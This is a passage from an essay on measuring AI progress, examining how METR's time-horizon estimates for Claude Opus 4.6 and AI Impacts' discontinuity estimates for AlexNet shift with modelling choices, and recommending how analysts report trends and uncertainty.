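Bot Mutiny reports that METR also made a less formal judgement, that a speed-up of about two was likely but that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Unlike the formal interval, such a judgement can reflect doubts about the benchmarks, the choice of models and the redacted evidence.

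The spread across specifications can also be much narrower than the confidence interval. To test how its time horizons depended on modelling choices, METR (2026) tried eleven other ways to relate a model's success rate to task length. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50 percent horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, while the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. If horizons double every four months, the methods differed by a little over two months of progress and the interval covered more than a year. Reporting only the agreement between methods would make the estimate look far more precise than it was.

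The interval is wide mainly because METR had few tasks. It had about 230, and none took more than 30 hours. When METR used only the tasks whose text was not public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of that difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on them.

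Changing the success curve can also have unexpected effects. In one trial, METR turned every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks are extremely unlikely under METR's usual curve, so a few of them flatten the curve, which also raises its predictions for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply.

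METR found that reasonable choices generally kept its estimates within the confidence interval, but it mostly changed one choice at a time. Using only private tasks lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40 percent. Other success curves lower estimates for recent models by up to 35 percent, and capping task lengths at eight hours lowers them by 10 to 15 percent. If these reductions multiplied, the Opus 4.6 horizon would be about four hours, below the interval. The reductions probably overlap, so this is close to a worst case, but measuring the overlap would require running the combinations.

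### Why specifications don't vote

Whether most estimates fall above or below a given value can depend on which scales are included. In the AlexNet table, four of the ten unadjusted estimates of the jump are above three years, so most are below. But AI Impacts expects a one-point improvement to become harder as errors become rarer, which counts against both raw error and the logarithm of accuracy. Leaving out those two scales removes four estimates, all below three years. Four of the remaining six are above three years, so the majority changes even though the data are the same.

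An analyst can shift the count, sometimes without meaning to, by including more versions of one idea than another. Trying six slightly different accelerating curves and one straight line counts acceleration six times and linear growth once. A median across specifications has the same problem, because it also depends on how many versions of each idea the analyst included. The analyst could give more weight to specifications with better reasons behind them, but the result would then depend mainly on those reasons, and the count would add little.

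Agreement among specifications is informative when their errors are at least partly independent. Specifications usually share the same data, so an error in the data affects all of them. Every estimate for AlexNet uses the same two earlier contests. If the 2010 test was a point harder, all ten unadjusted estimates are too low, and their agreement would be no evidence against that difference in difficulty.

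To get a probability from a set of specifications, the analyst can simulate many histories in which the old trend continues, run every specification on each history, and count how often the estimates as a group look as extreme as those from the real history. This isn't possible for AlexNet, because two earlier results are too few to estimate how irregular the simulated histories should be.

### Do very large jumps survive?

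Grace responds to worries about analysis choices in a note to the 2020 results. She writes that she has corrected enough errors to expect more, and that further checking could change many details. But she says small ambiguities would often not matter, because AI Impacts was interested in very large effects. She would be surprised if the list of robust discontinuities gained or lost more than three entries.

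The AlexNet table gives a rough idea of how large a jump must be to remain large under every specification. With the year that passed added back, AlexNet represents between 1.8 and 11.1 years of progress across the twenty specifications, a factor of about six. If other jumps were equally sensitive, a jump would have to reach about 70 years in its most favourable specification to stay above ten years in its least favourable one, and a jump of 100 years would shrink to about 15. By this standard, Grace is right that a jump of several centuries can survive a good deal of ambiguity.

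On a test with a maximum score, however, size alone may not be enough. Even a perfect score in 2012 would have been only 4.7 years ahead of the top-three trend on raw error. An error rate of 3.5 percent in 2012 would have been at least ten years early under all the specifications that don't use raw error or the logarithm of accuracy. ResNet won the contest in 2015 with a similar error rate, 3.57 percent.

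The estimates would still have disagreed about the size of such a jump. Without the one-point adjustment, they would range from 10 years for the top three on log-odds to 74 years for the winners on the reciprocal scale. An extreme result can therefore make it clear whether a jump passes a threshold, even when the jump's size remains very uncertain.

However, changing the curve can shrink even a very large jump. Fitting a hyperbola cut the *Great Eastern*'s lead by a factor of more than 30.

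Nuclear weapons allow a similar test. In Grace's round numbers, chemical explosives had quadrupled in strength over about a thousand years. If the trend is a hyperbola in which the reciprocal of strength falls steadily, it reaches infinity about 330 years later, so no explosive could be further ahead of the trend than that. If the cube of the reciprocal falls steadily instead, as in the form AI Impacts used for ships, the limit is 16 years. An exponential trend puts nuclear weapons thousands of years ahead.

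This doesn't make nuclear weapons an ordinary development, because nothing in that history suggests that chemical explosives were heading toward infinite strength. Grace's reply is convincing when the remaining doubts are about the accuracy of the data or which ordinary curve to use, but it fails when an accelerating curve is also defensible. Claims about AI results usually involve a few months or a few years, so they are sensitive to much smaller changes than this.

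### What a measurement should report

Other people can try different specifications only if they have the data. dprkay could redraw METR's graph because METR had published the scores in it, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with the evidence it redacted. Analysts should list every earlier result with its date, including those they left out of the trend.

The analyst should also name the curve and give a reason for choosing it. Fitting the earlier results is a poor reason when there are only two, since every curve in the AlexNet table fits them. The analyst should say when the window begins and why, and whether the trend follows records, main releases or some other group. The estimate needs an interval, or a statement that the history is too short to provide one. The analyst should report the spread across other defensible specifications next to the interval and label it separately.

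The winning error rates in the ImageNet contest were 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 16.4 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won. AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead of the earlier winners' trend on the logarithm of error, a scale chosen because each further point of improvement is probably harder than the last. The trend uses both earlier contests, the only ones available, and two results are too few to give a confidence interval. Across the five scales, and using either the winners or the top three, AlexNet's lead ranges from 0.8 to 5.7 years. Lowering the 2010 error rates by one percentage point would raise the upper figure to 10.1 years.

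An analyst who chooses the method after seeing the new result can pick almost any number in that range and defend it. Choosing the method beforehand prevents this, even if the method turns out to be poor. Epoch AI partly did this by selecting six months as its main forecasting period before comparing the curves.

For a benchmark still in use, the analyst can also publish the trend line and its prediction interval now. Nobody knows when the next model will appear, so the analyst would give the interval for a series of future dates. In the earlier example with five results, the analyst would have published a range of 40 to 52 percent for year 5 before anyone knew that the new system would score 60.
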